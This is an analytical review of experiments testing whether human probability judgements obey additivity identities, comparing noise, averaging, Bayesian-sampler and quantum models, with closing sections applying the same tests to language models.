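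Individual values of X were often 20 or 30 points away from the average of zero, with a standard deviation of 27.7. Under the noise model, this spread gives a rough estimate of how many memories the students consulted for each answer. X combines four independent estimates, so its standard deviation should be twice that of a single estimate. With a noise rate of 0.25 and ten remembered episodes, that is about 27 points, close to the observed figure. The students would therefore have based each answer on only about ten remembered days, unless something other than misreading also made their answers vary.

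### Averaging X with Y

For the second experiment, *Surprisingly Rational* pools the values of X and Y instead of relying on each separately. The pooled mean is −0.01, and the predicted value of zero lies within the 99.9% confidence interval. Pooling hides that one mean was almost 4 points below zero and the other almost 4 points above.

These deviations are probably too large to dismiss as chance. If all 594 values were independent, the means of X and Y would be 3.4 and 3.1 standard errors from zero. The true uncertainty is greater, because each student supplied nine values, and each judgement of a single event, such as "cloudy", was used in three of them.

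There is a more basic objection to the pooled figure. X stays the same if A and B change places, but Y changes sign:

Y(B, A) = P(B) + P(A and not B) − P(A) − P(B and not A) = −Y(A, B).

The theory doesn't determine whether "cloudy" or "rainy" should be A, but the choice can change the result. If the researchers had labelled every pair the other way round, the same answers would have given a mean of −3.82 for Y and a pooled mean of about −3.9 instead of roughly zero.

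The deviations are still small compared with the excess of 25 points in Z1 to Z4. The data are much more consistent with most of the bias cancelling in X and Y than with all of it cancelling.

### Eight sums, three separate results

Eight sums built from six judgements cannot all provide separate evidence. The overlap is easiest to see with nonsensical answers. Suppose someone gives these percentages:

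| A | B | A and B | A or B | A and not B | B and not A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 50 | 20 | 70 | 40 |

The four basic sums are then Z1 = 30, Z2 = 140, Z3 = 110 and Z4 = 0. No theory of judgement predicts such numbers, yet the following equalities hold:

- Z5 = Z1 + Z3 = Z2 + Z4 = 140
- Z6 = Z3 + Z4 = 110
- X = Z1 − Z4 = Z2 − Z3 = 30
- Y = Z1 − Z2 = Z4 − Z3 = −110

These identities follow from the definitions, so they hold for any answers. For example, P(B) cancels in Z2 + Z4, so the sum equals Z5.

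Once Z1 to Z4 all average about 25, Z5 and Z6 must average about 50. *Surprisingly Rational* presents this doubling as a further prediction that the data confirmed, but it follows from arithmetic alone. X is the difference between Z2 and Z3, and Y is the difference between Z4 and Z3, so Z1 to Z4 are equal exactly when X and Y are both zero. Their agreement is therefore not a separate result from X and Y being zero.

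Any three of Z1 to Z4 determine the fourth and the other four sums, so the experiment yields only three separate numbers for each pair of events. One of them is needed to estimate the model's noise rate, which leaves only two separate tests of its equations, X = 0 and Y = 0. The model also requires the common value of Z1 to Z4 to lie between 0 and 0.5, and it did.

The means printed in the paper's preprint do not satisfy all the equalities. Z2 + Z4 matches Z5, and Z3 + Z4 matches Z6, but Z1 + Z3 is 51.87 instead of 48.74. Z4 − Z3 is −0.27, while the printed mean of Y is 3.82. Errors in the preprint's values for Z1 and Y would explain both mismatches, and the journal version may differ. Until the discrepancies are resolved, the mean of Y is a weak basis for any conclusion, including that it offsets X.

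The overlap also inflates the average correlation of 0.79 among the six estimates of each student's noise rate, one from each of Z1 to Z6. The Z5 estimate is the average of the Z2 and Z4 estimates, and the Z6 estimate is the average of the Z3 and Z4 estimates. Even if all students had the same noise rate and each judgement had an independent error of the same size, the six estimates from one pair of events would correlate at about 0.35 on average. The estimates from Z1 to Z4 alone would correlate at about 0.11. Real differences between students probably account for a good part of the 0.79, but not all of it.

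### A larger set of identities

In *A model of conditional probability judgment*, Costello and Watts (2016) tested sixteen sums with new participants. Six of the sums were X, Y and Z1 to Z4. The other ten involved conditional probabilities, which the original noise model did not cover, such as the probability that a day is rainy given that it is cloudy.

In the extended model, a person judging this probability picks out the remembered days that seem to have been cloudy and counts how many of them also seem to have been rainy. Both readings can be wrong. Multiplying the average estimate of "rainy given cloudy" by the average estimate of "cloudy" gives the chance that a day reads as both cloudy and rainy. Starting from "cloudy given rainy" and multiplying by "rainy" gives the same chance. The difference between the two products should therefore average zero:

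P(A given B) × P(B) − P(B given A) × P(A) = 0.

This is a form of Bayes' rule. A direct judgement of "A and B" gives a different result, because in the model that event has its own mark, which the person reads only once. In the example with 60 cloudy days and 40 rainy ones, the average direct estimate of "cloudy and rainy" is 0.38 and the product of the two other estimates is 0.314, which leaves a difference of 0.066.

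In general, the leftover is

d(1 − d) − d(1 − 2d)q,

where q is the probability that exactly one of the two events happens. It ranges from d(1 − d) when q is 0 to d² when q is 1. Costello and Watts take the midpoint, d/2, as their prediction for four of the sums.

The analysis included 60 of the 62 Dublin undergraduates who took part. Each student answered 50 questions, ten about each of five pairs of weather events. One group judged pairs such as cold and rainy, and the other judged pairs such as icy and snowy.

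| Sum | First block | Second block | Model's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.00 | −0.03 | 0 |
| Y | −0.01 | −0.08 | 0 |
| Z1 | 0.24 | 0.17 | d |
| Z2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | d |
| Z3 | 0.25 | 0.28 | d |
| Z4 | 0.24 | 0.20 | d |
| Bayes' rule | −0.01 | 0.00 | 0 |
| Five other sums with conditional probabilities | −0.02 to 0.01 | 0.00 to 0.02 | 0 |
| Four sums comparing "A and B" with conditional probabilities | 0.12 to 0.14 | 0.10 to 0.12 | d/2 |

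These means satisfy every equality among X, Y and Z1 to Z4 and reproduce the earlier pattern, including an excess of about 24 points. In the first block, X and Y were very close to zero. In the second, Y was −0.08, and Z1 to Z4 ranged from 0.17 to 0.28. The equalities require Z1 to Z4 to be unequal when Y is not zero.

The sixteen sums again provide less evidence than sixteen independent tests would. Each of the six conditional sums that should be zero is the difference between two of the four that should be d/2. For example, subtracting one comparison with "A and B" from another gives the sum for Bayes' rule. The ten conditional sums therefore contain only four separate numbers, and all sixteen sums contain seven. The prediction of d/2 is also loose. With d = 0.235, the model allows any value from about 0.06 to 0.18, depending on the events, and all the observed means lie well inside that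 range.

The correlations in this study are easier to interpret because Costello and Watts calculated them for Z1 to Z4 without adding Z5 and Z6. The average was 0.57, well above the 0.11 that shared judgements alone might produce, and five of the six were statistically significant. People who were more subadditive on one division of the events therefore tended to be more subadditive on the others.

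The two people left out of the analysis had given the same answer to every question. They would have passed the tests of X, Y and Bayes' rule perfectly, since equal numbers cancel in all three. In the noise model, someone who always answers 50% has a noise rate of 0.5. A value of zero for X is therefore informative only if people's answers also vary with the events they are asked about. The remaining students' answers did vary in this way. When Costello and Watts split each block into two random halves, the halves' average answers to the 50 questions correlated at 0.96 in one block and 0.97 in the other.

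### Other events and other laboratories

Fisher and Wolfe (2014), in *Are People Naïve Probability Theorists?*, tested the noise account in two experiments with different material. Costello and Watts report in *Invariants in probabilistic reasoning* that these experiments used 34 scenarios describing people's personalities, and that X averaged −0.03 and the Bayes' rule sum −0.01. This is useful support because people are unlikely to judge a fictional person's job by counting remembered days. But Fisher and Wolfe did not collect the "and not" judgements, so their data cannot show whether Z3 and Z4 were positive at the same time.

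Costello and Watts also report an experiment on six pairs of future political and economic events, such as Britain and Greece each leaving the European Union. X averaged −0.07, Z3 0.38 and Z4 0.43. The equalities then give 0.36 for Z1, 0.31 for Z2 and 0.74 for Z5. The Z5 value means that people's estimates for the three exclusive parts of "A or B" added up to 74 percentage points more than their estimate for the whole.

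That is a very large excess for three parts. To produce it, the model must have a noise rate of half that amount, 0.37, for these combined events. At that rate, people's average estimates would all lie between 37% and 63%, however likely the combination. Errors in remembering past cases do not easily explain such judgements, since the events had not happened. Costello, Watts and Fisher reply in *Surprising rationality in probability judgment* that remembering and imagining are similar processes, so people could imagine possible futures and count those, with the same kind of errors.

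For the 16 pairs of events in these two studies, the mean value of X ranged from −0.19 to 0.08. The lowest mean came from the pair "Europe has grown noticeably poorer" and "unemployment in Europe is above 20%", and all the others were within 0.08 of zero. About 30 people judged each weather pair, so the standard error of each of those means is about 0.05. The individual results therefore rule out large violations, but a violation of 0.05 could easily go undetected.

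Costello and Watts also conclude that the rule holds in individual people's answers, but their evidence supports it only on average. For each person, they plotted the sum of their estimates for A and for B against the sum of their estimates for "A and B" and "A or B". The 498 points lay symmetrically around the line of equality, with a correlation of 0.82, and a statistical test of the average difference between the two sums favoured equality by a factor of about 20. This shows that people's errors went in both directions about equally. However, the points were widely scattered around the line, so few individual sets of answers can have obeyed the rule closely.

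*The Bayesian Sampler* (Zhu, Sanborn and Chater, 2020) reports similar tests that a University of Warwick group ran in England. The researchers asked 59 people about the pairs icy/frosty and normal/typical, and analysed answers from another 84 about cold/rainy and windy/cloudy. Everyone answered each question three times, and the researchers averaged the answers before calculating eighteen sums. The general pattern was the same as in Dublin, with several sums clearly different from zero.

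The Warwick experiments also found pairs of events for which the sums did not cancel. For cold and rainy, and for windy and cloudy, the evidence mostly favoured zero for four conditional sums that the noise model predicts to be zero. For the other two pairs, whose members nearly always occur together, seven of the eight sums differed reliably from zero. They were positive for icy and frosty, which are rare, and mostly negative for normal and typical, which are common. The noise model as published predicts neither deviation. The earlier agreement with the model on these sums evidently depended in part on which weather events were chosen.

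### Why X tends to fall slightly below zero

The means of X are now 0.01, −0.04, 0.00, −0.03, −0.07 and −0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. Most are slightly negative, as are the values for 12 of the 16 individual pairs. The average of −0.03 is about two standard errors below zero.

One possible reason is that combined events are harder to judge. Costello and colleagues give "and" and "or" judgements a higher noise rate than single events, partly to explain why well over half of people commit the conjunction fallacy in some experiments. If the rate is d for single events and d + e for combined ones, the average of X becomes

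X = 2e × [P(A) + P(B) − 1].

With e = 0.05 and probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2, X is −0.05. X should be negative for two rare events and positive for two common ones. The other sums also change. Z1 becomes d + 2e × P(A) and Z3 becomes d + 2e × [1 − P(A)], so they no longer have to be equal.

This fits several results. X was −0.07 for cold and icy days and −0.05 for icy and snowy ones, and Zhu and colleagues say that earlier work had found predictable deviations in X for individual pairs. But X was −0.02 for cloudy and rainy days, both common in Ireland, although the formula suggests a positive number. With a standard error of 0.05, a single pair is not enough to show whether the formula is right. Fisher and Wolfe found no more noise in "or" judgements than in "and" judgements, which is consistent with using the same extra amount for both.

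Extending the model makes X a less strict test. In the original model, X had to be zero for every pair of events. In the extended model, it has to be zero only for pairs whose probabilities add up to 1, and its mean has to be zero only if those sums average 1 over the pairs in an experiment. A mean near zero therefore partly reflects which events the experimenter chose.

People's reactions to descriptions could also make X negative. Since X = Z2 − Z3, it compares the excess when the whole is an explicit "A or B" with the excess when the whole is a single packed event, such as "cloudy". If naming the members of a category raises its estimate, as Rottenstreich and Tversky found for homicide, the excess should be larger for the packed whole, making X negative. The two sums also use different parts, so the comparison does not isolate this effect. But at 4 points out of 25, the values of X allow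 only a modest effect of this kind in judgements of the weather.

### Pairs that cannot happen together

The identity X = 0 has an odd consequence for the exclusive events with which the study of subadditivity began. If A and B cannot both happen, P(A) + P(B) − P(A or B) is the ordinary excess, and X is that excess minus the estimate for "A and B". So if X is zero, then

excess = estimate for "A and B".

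Suppose people put the probability of death from cancer at 18%, from a heart attack at 22% and from "cancer or a heart attack" at 33% (the last figure is invented). The two separate estimates add up to 40%, which is 7 points more than the combined one. For X = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) to be zero, people would have to give a 7% probability to a death having both cancer and a heart attack as its single cause, which is impossible.

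The noise model does predict this. Every remembered death carries a 0 for "cancer and heart attack", and a person who misreads 7% of those marks will count 7% of deaths as both. In practice, anyone who sees that the combination is impossible will answer 0%, and X will then equal the full subadditive excess instead of zero. *Surprisingly Rational* allows for such cases by suggesting that conscious reasoning occasionally checks and corrects estimates from memory. If a correction removed the error from only one of the four judgements, the errors would no longer cancel.

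The weather pairs in Dublin rarely raised this problem, because even a sunny day can have snow. Fisher and Wolfe did include mutually exclusive events and report that the noise model fitted them less well than overlapping events or pairs in which one event includes the other. The model also fitted identical and independent events less well, so the impossibility of both events happening cannot be the only cause of the misfit. The misfit was clearest in a measure of whether a person's answers, taken together, matched the logical relation between the events. A direct test would be to ask people for all four judgements about plainly exclusive events, such as two candidates winning the same election, and see whether their estimate for "both win" is as large as their excess.

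## Whether averaging, sampling or quantum models explain the same sums

Costello and Watts take the near-zero averages of X and Y as evidence that people judge probabilities by the rules of probability theory, with random error added. This inference works only if rules that break probability theory would give different averages, but at least one such rule gives the same zeros.

### Averaging the two probabilities

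Nilsson, Winman and colleagues (2009), in *Linda is not a bearded lady*, proposed that people judge a combined event by taking a weighted average of the probabilities of the two single events. For "A and B", the less likely event gets the larger weight. For "A or B", the more likely one does. If a and b are the judged probabilities of A and B, and w is the larger weight, then

"A and B" = w × min(a, b) + (1 − w) × max(a, b)

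"A or B" = w × max(a, b) + (1 − w) × min(a, b).

Suppose also that people give "not A" a probability of 1 − a. With a = 0.6, b = 0.3 and w = 0.8, the rule gives these judgements:

| Event | Calculation | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.6 | 0.36 |
| A or B | 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3 | 0.54 |
| A and not B | 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.7 | 0.62 |
| B and not A | 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.4 | 0.32 |

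These judgements are incoherent, because "A and not B" gets 0.62 and A alone gets only 0.6. Yet X (0.6 + 0.3 − 0.36 − 0.54) and Y (0.6 + 0.32 − 0.3 − 0.62) both equal 0. Z1 to Z4 each equal 0.38, and Z5 equals 0.76. Costello and Watts found the same pattern in Dublin, though the excess is larger here.

X is zero because the weights swap. "A and B" gives a weight of 0.2 to a and 0.8 to b, and "A or B" does the reverse, so the weights on each event add up to 1. The terms must therefore cancel if people use the same weight for both questions, although Costello and Watts supposed that this was a coincidence. If people used 0.8 for "and" but 0.7 for "or", X would be 0.03, which is too small for most of the experiments to detect.

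Nilsson, Juslin and Winman, three of the rule's proposers, made this objection in 2016, showing that averaging implies every prediction about sums that Costello and Watts had tested. Costello and Watts argued in a reply that year that the noise model could explain the findings their critics had raised against it. The results for sums still do not favour the noise model over averaging, because both predict them equally well.

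According to *Configurative Weighting as a Two-Plane Approximation of Bayesian Estimates*, when people know the probabilities of A and B only roughly, a weighted average of the two can approximate the true probability of "A and B" better than their product does.

Averaging always puts "A and B" above the less likely event, unless the two events are equally likely or w is 1, so everyone should commit the conjunction fallacy every time. In the first Dublin weather experiment, the rate ranged from 37% to 66% across twelve pairs, so averaging needs random error too. The average also doesn't depend on how often the two events occur together, but *Quantum Probability Explanations for Probability Judgment 'Errors'* (Busemeyer, Franco and Pothos, 2018) reviews evidence that the fallacy is more common when one event makes the other more likely.

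### A sum that separates averaging from noise

For any two events, averaging gives

Z1 = Z2 = Z3 = Z4 = ½ − (w − ½)(|a + b − 1| + |a − b|).

If M is the distance between 50% and the probability of whichever event is further from 50%, the last bracket equals 2M and the formula becomes ½ − (2w − 1)M. In the example, M is 0.2, so the formula gives 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.38. The excess should therefore shrink as the more extreme event's probability moves away from 50%. In the original noise model, the excess should be d for every pair.

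Extra noise in combined events, e, makes this contrast less clear because it lets Z1 to Z4 vary between d and d + 2e. But Z5 contains only combined events, so its average is 2(d + e) for every pair. Any model that uses a single linear formula to turn true probabilities into average estimates also gives the same average Z5 for every pair, since the true probabilities cancel and leave twice the formula's constant term. Under averaging, Z5 is 1 − 2(2w − 1)M and should vary across pairs.

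Costello and colleagues give the averages for each of the nine weather pairs in the second Dublin experiment:

| Pair | Average Z5 |
|---|---|
| Rainy, windy | 0.67 |
| Cold, cloudy | 0.58 |
| Cloudy, rainy | 0.57 |
| Windy, cold | 0.55 |
| Cold, sunny | 0.47 |
| Cloudy, icy | 0.46 |
| Sunny, rainy | 0.40 |
| Sunny, icy | 0.39 |
| Icy, windy | 0.38 |

Z5 does not look constant. Each average has a standard error of about 0.05, and the highest and lowest of the nine differ by 0.29, nearly four standard errors of the difference. Comparing the extremes exaggerates the variation, but chance is still an unlikely explanation. Differences in noise between people cannot explain the variation either, because the same 66 students judged every pair.

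Averaging does not fit much better. In the first weather experiment, other students at the same university gave windy days an average of 72% and sunny days 39%, so "sunny" is closer to 50%. Under averaging, replacing "windy" with "sunny" in the pair rainy and windy should therefore lower M or leave it unchanged, and raise Z5 or leave it unchanged. Instead, Z5 dropped from 0.67 to 0.40.

This check is rough because M has to come from each person's own answers, and many extreme answers can average close to 50%. The raw data are public, so a proper test is possible. In the averages, every pair of common kinds of weather had a larger excess than every pair that included sun or ice, a pattern that neither simple model predicts.

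The same figures explain why the printed means of this experiment don't match. For windy and cold, the published Z1 is 0.56, but by the equality Z5 = Z1 + Z3 it should be 0.55 − 0.26 = 0.29. Correcting that entry lowers the mean of Z1 by 0.03, the size of the mismatch, and lowers the mean of Y from almost 4 points to about zero. The mean of X stays at about −4 points, so the pooled mean of X and Y becomes roughly −2 instead of −0.01.

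### How much noise, and how rational?

The other critics in 2016, Crupi and Tentori, did not address the sums. In *Noisy Probability Judgment, the Conjunction Fallacy, and Rationality*, they pointed out that a noisy judge who commits the conjunction fallacy is still systematically biased, whatever the cause, so the judge's answers are not rational even if the process is called rational. Costello and colleagues accept this. Their claim is about the hidden counting process, which they compare to a "black box", not the estimates it produces.

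Crupi and Tentori also doubted that noise causes the fallacy. Earlier experiments by Tentori, Crupi and Russo had linked it to *inductive confirmation*, the degree to which one piece of information makes another more likely. If being outspoken and socially conscious makes it more likely that Linda is a feminist, people may judge "bank teller and feminist" more probable than "bank teller" for that reason. In those experiments, confirmation predicted the fallacy better than the gap between the two single probabilities did. Costello and Watts answered that the noise model can reproduce these results for some values of d and e. In 2018 they conceded that this answer was not fully convincing without a reason to expect those values.

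A related difficulty is that the model needs different amounts of noise to explain different findings. Z1 to Z4 imply a mean noise level of 0.25, which Costello and colleagues call unreasonably high because about 0.1 had worked best for conjunction fallacies in other data. They argue that a few large values raise the mean and that the most common value is near 0.1.

Their own simulation only partly supports this argument. They created 10,000 artificial judges for each pair, with coherent underlying probabilities, d between 0 and 0.25, and e between 0 and 0.1. The judges' fallacy rates came within about 7 percentage points of people's, but Z1 to Z4 averaged 0.19, compared with about 0.25 in the experiment. The excess in an additivity test is also an average, so noise at this level accounts for only about three quarters of it.

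Low estimates are a further problem for the noise model, in which the average estimate of a combined event cannot fall below d + e. The students in the first weather experiment gave "sunny and sleety" an average of 18%, so d + e was at most about 0.18 for that event. In the second experiment, Z5 implies that d + e was 0.25 on average and 0.33 for rainy and windy. A single noise rate for all combined events cannot fit both results unless the two groups of students differed a good deal.

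### Correcting for a small sample

Zhu and colleagues accept the noise model's formula for average estimates but explain it differently. In their *Bayesian sampler*, people remember or imagine N instances without misreading any, then adjust for the small sample. For example, someone who throws one ball at a coconut and knocks it down should not conclude that every throw will succeed. A sensible correction adds β imaginary successes and β imaginary failures to the count. With β = 1, one success in one throw gives an estimate of (1 + 1)/(1 + 2), or two thirds.

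If the true share of instances is p, the average estimate is

(Np + β)/(N + 2β).

This equals the noise model's (1 − 2d)p + d when d = β/(N + 2β). For example, a sample of N = 8 instances with β = 1 gives d = 0.1. All the noise model's predictions about average excesses and totals for single and combined events therefore follow without any noise in memory. Using a smaller sample for combined events, which are harder to check, has the same effect as e in the noise model.

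If β suits the events, the correction makes each estimate more accurate on average, but the estimates are no longer additive. Zhu and colleagues consider this reasonable, because people who draw a new sample for every question could not be perfectly coherent anyway. The judge is still open to a Dutch book. The correction also pulls the estimate for each of four exclusive outcomes towards 50%, although four such outcomes cannot all have a probability of 50%. A person who kept the number of outcomes in mind would pull the estimates towards 25%, and the excess in their sum would disappear.

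The size of the observed excess is hard to explain with this model too. A d of 0.25 requires N = 2β. With β = 1, people would consult only two instances and could answer only 25%, 50% or 75%. Zhu and colleagues estimated β at 0.27 from how often British texts use phrases such as "doubtful" and "likely". At that value, people would consult about half an instance. Ten instances would require β = 5, a strong expectation that most probabilities lie near 50%. *How many instances come to mind when making probability estimates?* proposes a way to estimate N separately, from how much people's judgements vary.

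Variation in the answers also helps to tell the two models apart. For an event that never happens, a noisy judge with d = 0.1 will misread some instances, so the answers will scatter around 10%. The Bayesian sampler finds no instances in any sample and answers exactly 10% every time. In general, the sampler's answers should vary less near the ends of its range than a noisy judge's do. *Investigating the symmetry of human probability judgment biases* reports that Sundh, Zhu, Chater and Sanborn compared averages with variances in this way and found evidence for the sampler's kind of correction.

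Conditional probabilities provide another test. A noisy judge finds the probability of A given B by counting misread instances of both events, while the sampler corrects a conditional probability just like any other. Take the sum

P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × P(not B) − P(A),

which probability theory sets at zero. The noise model also predicts zero. Now suppose that A and B always occur together, each with probability 0.2, and that d is 0.1. The sampler's average estimates are 0.9 for A given B, 0.1 for A given not B, and 0.26 for A and for B. The sum is 0.9 × 0.26 + 0.1 × 0.74 − 0.26 = 0.048. If both events had a probability of 0.8, it would be −0.048.

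The deviations in the Warwick experiment had these signs for the rare pair of events and mostly had them for the common pair. Zhu and colleagues chose the pairs because the sampler predicted this difference, so the result is better evidence than a fit found afterwards.

### Quantum probability

In 2011, Jerome Busemeyer and three co-authors published a model that replaces the usual probability calculus with the one used in quantum theory. They chose it because, in quantum theory, considering one question can change the answer to the next. They did not claim that the brain works by quantum physics.

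The quantum model represents a person's state of mind as an arrow of length 1 and each event as a direction. The probability of an event is the squared length of the arrow's projection onto the event's direction. Suppose the arrow points 30° to one side of "Linda is a feminist" (A), and "Linda is a bank teller" (B) lies 30° to the other side. The arrow is 60° from B, so B has a probability of cos² 60° = 0.25. Someone who considers A first gives it a probability of cos² 30° = 0.75. The arrow then moves to A, which is 30° from B, so "A and B" gets 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.56. This is higher than the 0.25 for B alone, so the model reproduces the conjunction fallacy.

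Reaching B by way of "not A" adds another 0.25 × 0.25 ≈ 0.06. The two routes total about 0.625, and the direct judgement of B is 0.375 lower. In the model, this difference is called *interference* and written δ, so here δ is −0.375. Busemeyer and colleagues use the same idea to explain the effects of unpacking, with a packed description corresponding to the direct judgement and a list to the separate routes. A negative δ makes the judged probability of homicide lower than that of a list of its kinds, while a positive δ can explain why people judge a category more probable than a list of its unlikely members.

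Interference arises only for *incompatible* events, which a person cannot consider together because they seldom occur together or call for different background knowledge. For compatible events, the model reduces to ordinary probability theory. It therefore makes different predictions about the sums:

| Sum | Noise model | Averaging (a = 0.6, b = 0.3, w = 0.8) | Quantum, compatible events | Quantum, the example above |
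|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.375 |
| Z1 and Z3 | d | 0.38 | 0 | 0 |
| Z2 | d | 0.38 | 0 | −0.375 |
| Z4 | d | 0.38 | 0 | 0.375 |
| Z5 | 2d | 0.76 | 0 | 0 |

The decisive sum is Z5, which the model predicts to be zero for both compatible and incompatible events, as long as people consider the events in a fixed order. Z5 equals both Z1 + Z3 and Z2 + Z4, so the prediction that the sums in each pair cancel out is not a separate test.

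### Four tests of the quantum model

Costello and colleagues tested these predictions in four experiments, two of which reanalysed the Dublin weather data. The first used the twelve weather pairs from the first Dublin experiment. People know these combinations well, so under the quantum model they should be compatible and produce few conjunction fallacies. But the fallacy rate exceeded 50% for eight of the twelve. The only pair with statistical evidence of incompatibility, sunny and sleety, had the lowest rate.

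The second experiment supplied the nine values of Z5 above, all well over zero. Costello and Watts (2016), in *A test of two models of probability judgment*, had already used the same data to check compatibility more directly. Half the students had read "windy and cold" and half "cold and windy". If the order in which people consider these events matters, the two groups should have given different answers. Their averages differed by half a percentage point, yet Z5 for the pair was 0.55. Word order had no statistically significant effect for any pair.

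The third experiment used future events in which A would come first and help cause B, such as a rise in cigarette tax followed by a fall in smoking. The quantum model assumes that people consider the cause first, so it predicts frequent fallacies for the effect but few for the cause. The 19 students judged "A and B" and its variants more likely than the cause (or its absence) in 33.7% of cases, and more likely than the effect (or its absence) in 29.7%. In the most extreme case, 17 of them thought it more likely that Dublin bus fares would stay down and passenger numbers would rise than that fares would stay down.

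This experiment also included "not A and not B", which completes a partition of four outcomes. The quantum model requires T to equal exactly 1, but it ranged from 1.60 to 1.88 across the five sets of events. The sample was small, but detecting an excess of 60 points or more does not require a large one.

Participants in the fourth experiment ranked events by likelihood, so a percentage scale could not have caused the errors. Costello and colleagues recruited 100 Americans online and kept the 85 who correctly answered that a man in a coma had no chance of going skiing that weekend. In one story, about a 60-year-old electrician named Jerry, 21% ranked "he recently won the lottery and will retire within five years" above the lottery win alone, and 6% ranked it above retirement alone. Over six stories, participants ranked the conjunction above the cause 18% of the time and above the effect 13%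 of the time. Both rates were 17% when the researchers counted only cases in which participants saw the causal link as strong.

These results count against the quantum model of 2011, but they do not establish the noise model, because averaging also gives a positive Z5 and a T between 1 and 2. Averaging predicts that people will judge "A and B" more likely than the less likely of the two events, whether that event is the cause or the effect. Here the less likely event is surely winning the lottery rather than retiring at 65.

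The quantum model also correctly predicts a pattern in how question order affects answers. In a 1997 Gallup poll, 76% of respondents called Al Gore honest when that question came first, but only 66% did so after a question about Bill Clinton. Costello and Watts explain that, under the model, the share of people who give the same answer to both questions, whether yes or no, should not depend on the order. In the Gallup poll, this share differed between the two orders by 0.3 percentage points, and the prediction has held across 72 national surveys. The noise model explains this pattern only with the added assumption that answering one question primes people's memories for the next.

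### Comparisons since 2023

*Quantum Sequential Sampler*, a later paper by Huang, Busemeyer and colleagues, addresses the failed sums by adding a second stage to the quantum model, in which a person builds up an answer over time before giving a number. The quantum stage explains conjunction and disjunction fallacies. The stated number can now differ from the underlying probability, so a nonzero Z5 no longer refutes the model, and the excess can arise while people turn a belief into a response. The printed percentage scale in Oslo gave some independent reason to look for the excess at that step.

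*Bridging the gap between subjective probability and probability judgments* (Huang, Busemeyer and colleagues, 2025) sets out the full version of the model. The 2023 conference paper reports that the model performed better than the Bayesian models on the largest data set of probability judgements so far. The original quantum model would have been unlikely to achieve that result, so the response stage must account for much of the model's success.

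A further comparison by Huang, Busemeyer and co-workers included scores on the cognitive reflection test, which measures how readily people question a tempting wrong answer. People with higher scores committed fewer fallacies and violated the identities less. The new quantum model fit this trend best, though the researchers also found limits to the model. The noise model and the Bayesian sampler did not account well for the average values of the "normality identities" or how those values varied with test scores.

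Huang, Busemeyer and Pothos (2023) also report that people generally tend to overestimate probabilities. Neither symmetric noise nor a symmetric correction would produce this upward bias. The bias could add to the excess even if no memories were misread, but it would also push totals for two outcomes above 1.

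## The same tests run on language models

In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) ran the identity tests on the language models GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two sizes of LLaMA-2. The models judged 24 pairs of events, half about English weather and half about political and social change. The identity sums departed from zero in the same pattern as people's, and the larger model in each family had smaller deviations. The models' answers to repeated questions varied most near 50%, as people's usually do.

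Zhu and Griffiths favour the Bayesian sampler as an explanation, arguing that a system trained to predict the next word is implicitly doing Bayesian inference. They accept that their data do not distinguish it from the noise model. They also note that a system that answered 50% to every question would produce much the same sums, so the pattern is weak evidence of how a system arrives at its answers.

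### Three labels, one question at a time

Li, He and Li (2026) tested additivity more directly in *Beyond Calibration*. They compared Qwen3.8-27B, a language model that anyone can download, with Jev, a commercial *decision model*, which returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text.

Each of their 160 items had three mutually exclusive labels. In 100 items, the task was to decide whether one sentence made another certainly true ("entailment"), certainly false ("contradiction") or neither ("neutral"). In the other 60, it was to decide whether passages from medical research supported a "yes" answer, supported a "no" answer or left the matter open. Every question defined the labels and stated that exactly one applied. They asked the models in separate requests whether the label was, for example, "neutral", "not neutral", or "either entailment or contradiction".

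This design doesn't require knowing the correct answers, because a coherent judge's probabilities always average 1/3 for single labels and 2/3 for negations and disjunctions.

| Average over the items | Coherent value | Jev | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total for the three labels | 1 | 1.14 | 0.71 |
| A label plus its negation | 1 | 1.05 | 0.74 |
| "X or Y" minus the sum of X and Y | 0 | −0.137 | −0.041 |
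| "X or Y" minus "not Z" | 0 | −0.050 | −0.063 |

Jev's judgements were subadditive, with a total above 1 on 159 of the 160 items. Qwen's total was below 1 on 132 items, yet it also gave disjunctions less probability than the sum of their parts. Both can be true because Qwen's judgements violated complementarity, which requires the probabilities of a label and of the disjunction of the other two to add up to 1. Qwen's added up to 0.67 on average, a shortfall of 0.33. The parts exceeded the disjunction by only 0.04, so the total was 1 + 0.04 − 0.33 = 0.71.

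Both systems also gave "entailment or contradiction" a lower probability than "not neutral", although support theory predicts that the unpacked description will get a probability at least as high. Forgetting could not have mattered much, since every question defined all three labels. But Li and colleagues used only one wording for each kind of question, and they cite an earlier test in which rewording a question changed Jev's answers as much as negating it did. The difference of 5 or 6 points may therefore depend on the wording.

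### A pull towards one half without visible noise

The following comparison of Jev's averages with the noise model is this report's own calculation. The model's formula, (1 − 2d)P + d, gives an average of 1/3 + d/3 for a single label. Jev's average was 0.380, which implies a d of about 0.14. With that value, the model predicts an average of 2/3 − d/3 = 0.62 for disjunctions, and predicts that the judgements for the two parts will sum to 0.14 more than the judgement for their disjunction. The observed figures were 0.62 and 0.137. The total of 1.14 is not further evidence for the model, because it is three times the average for single labels.

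The formula fails for negations. "Not neutral" is the same event as "entailment or contradiction", so it should also average 0.62, but negations averaged 0.67. The formula also fails to describe individual answers. With d at 0.14, average answers should lie between 0.14 and 0.86, but Jev's answers ranged from 0.01 to 0.99. The pull towards one half was evidently weaker for some items than for others.

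Random misreading is also unlikely to cause this pull towards one half. When Li and colleagues repeated their questions, Jev's answers changed by only 0.012 on average, and 39% did not change at all. If Jev misread one mark in seven, it would have to read about 1,000 remembered episodes per answer to be this stable, according to the noise model's variance formula, d(1 − d)/m. The Dublin students' answers implied about ten episodes per answer. A fixed distortion explains Jev's results more simply, and it can pull estimates towards one half without visible random error. Repeating the questions cannot rule out errors that became fixed during training, because those would recur every time.

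Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, found even greater stability in GPT-OSS-120B, a downloadable model from OpenAI. They asked it for the probability that a stock's next daily return would fall in each of four ranges and in every combination of those ranges. Over five repetitions, 95% of the answers were identical. Averaging the repetitions therefore did little to make the answers coherent.

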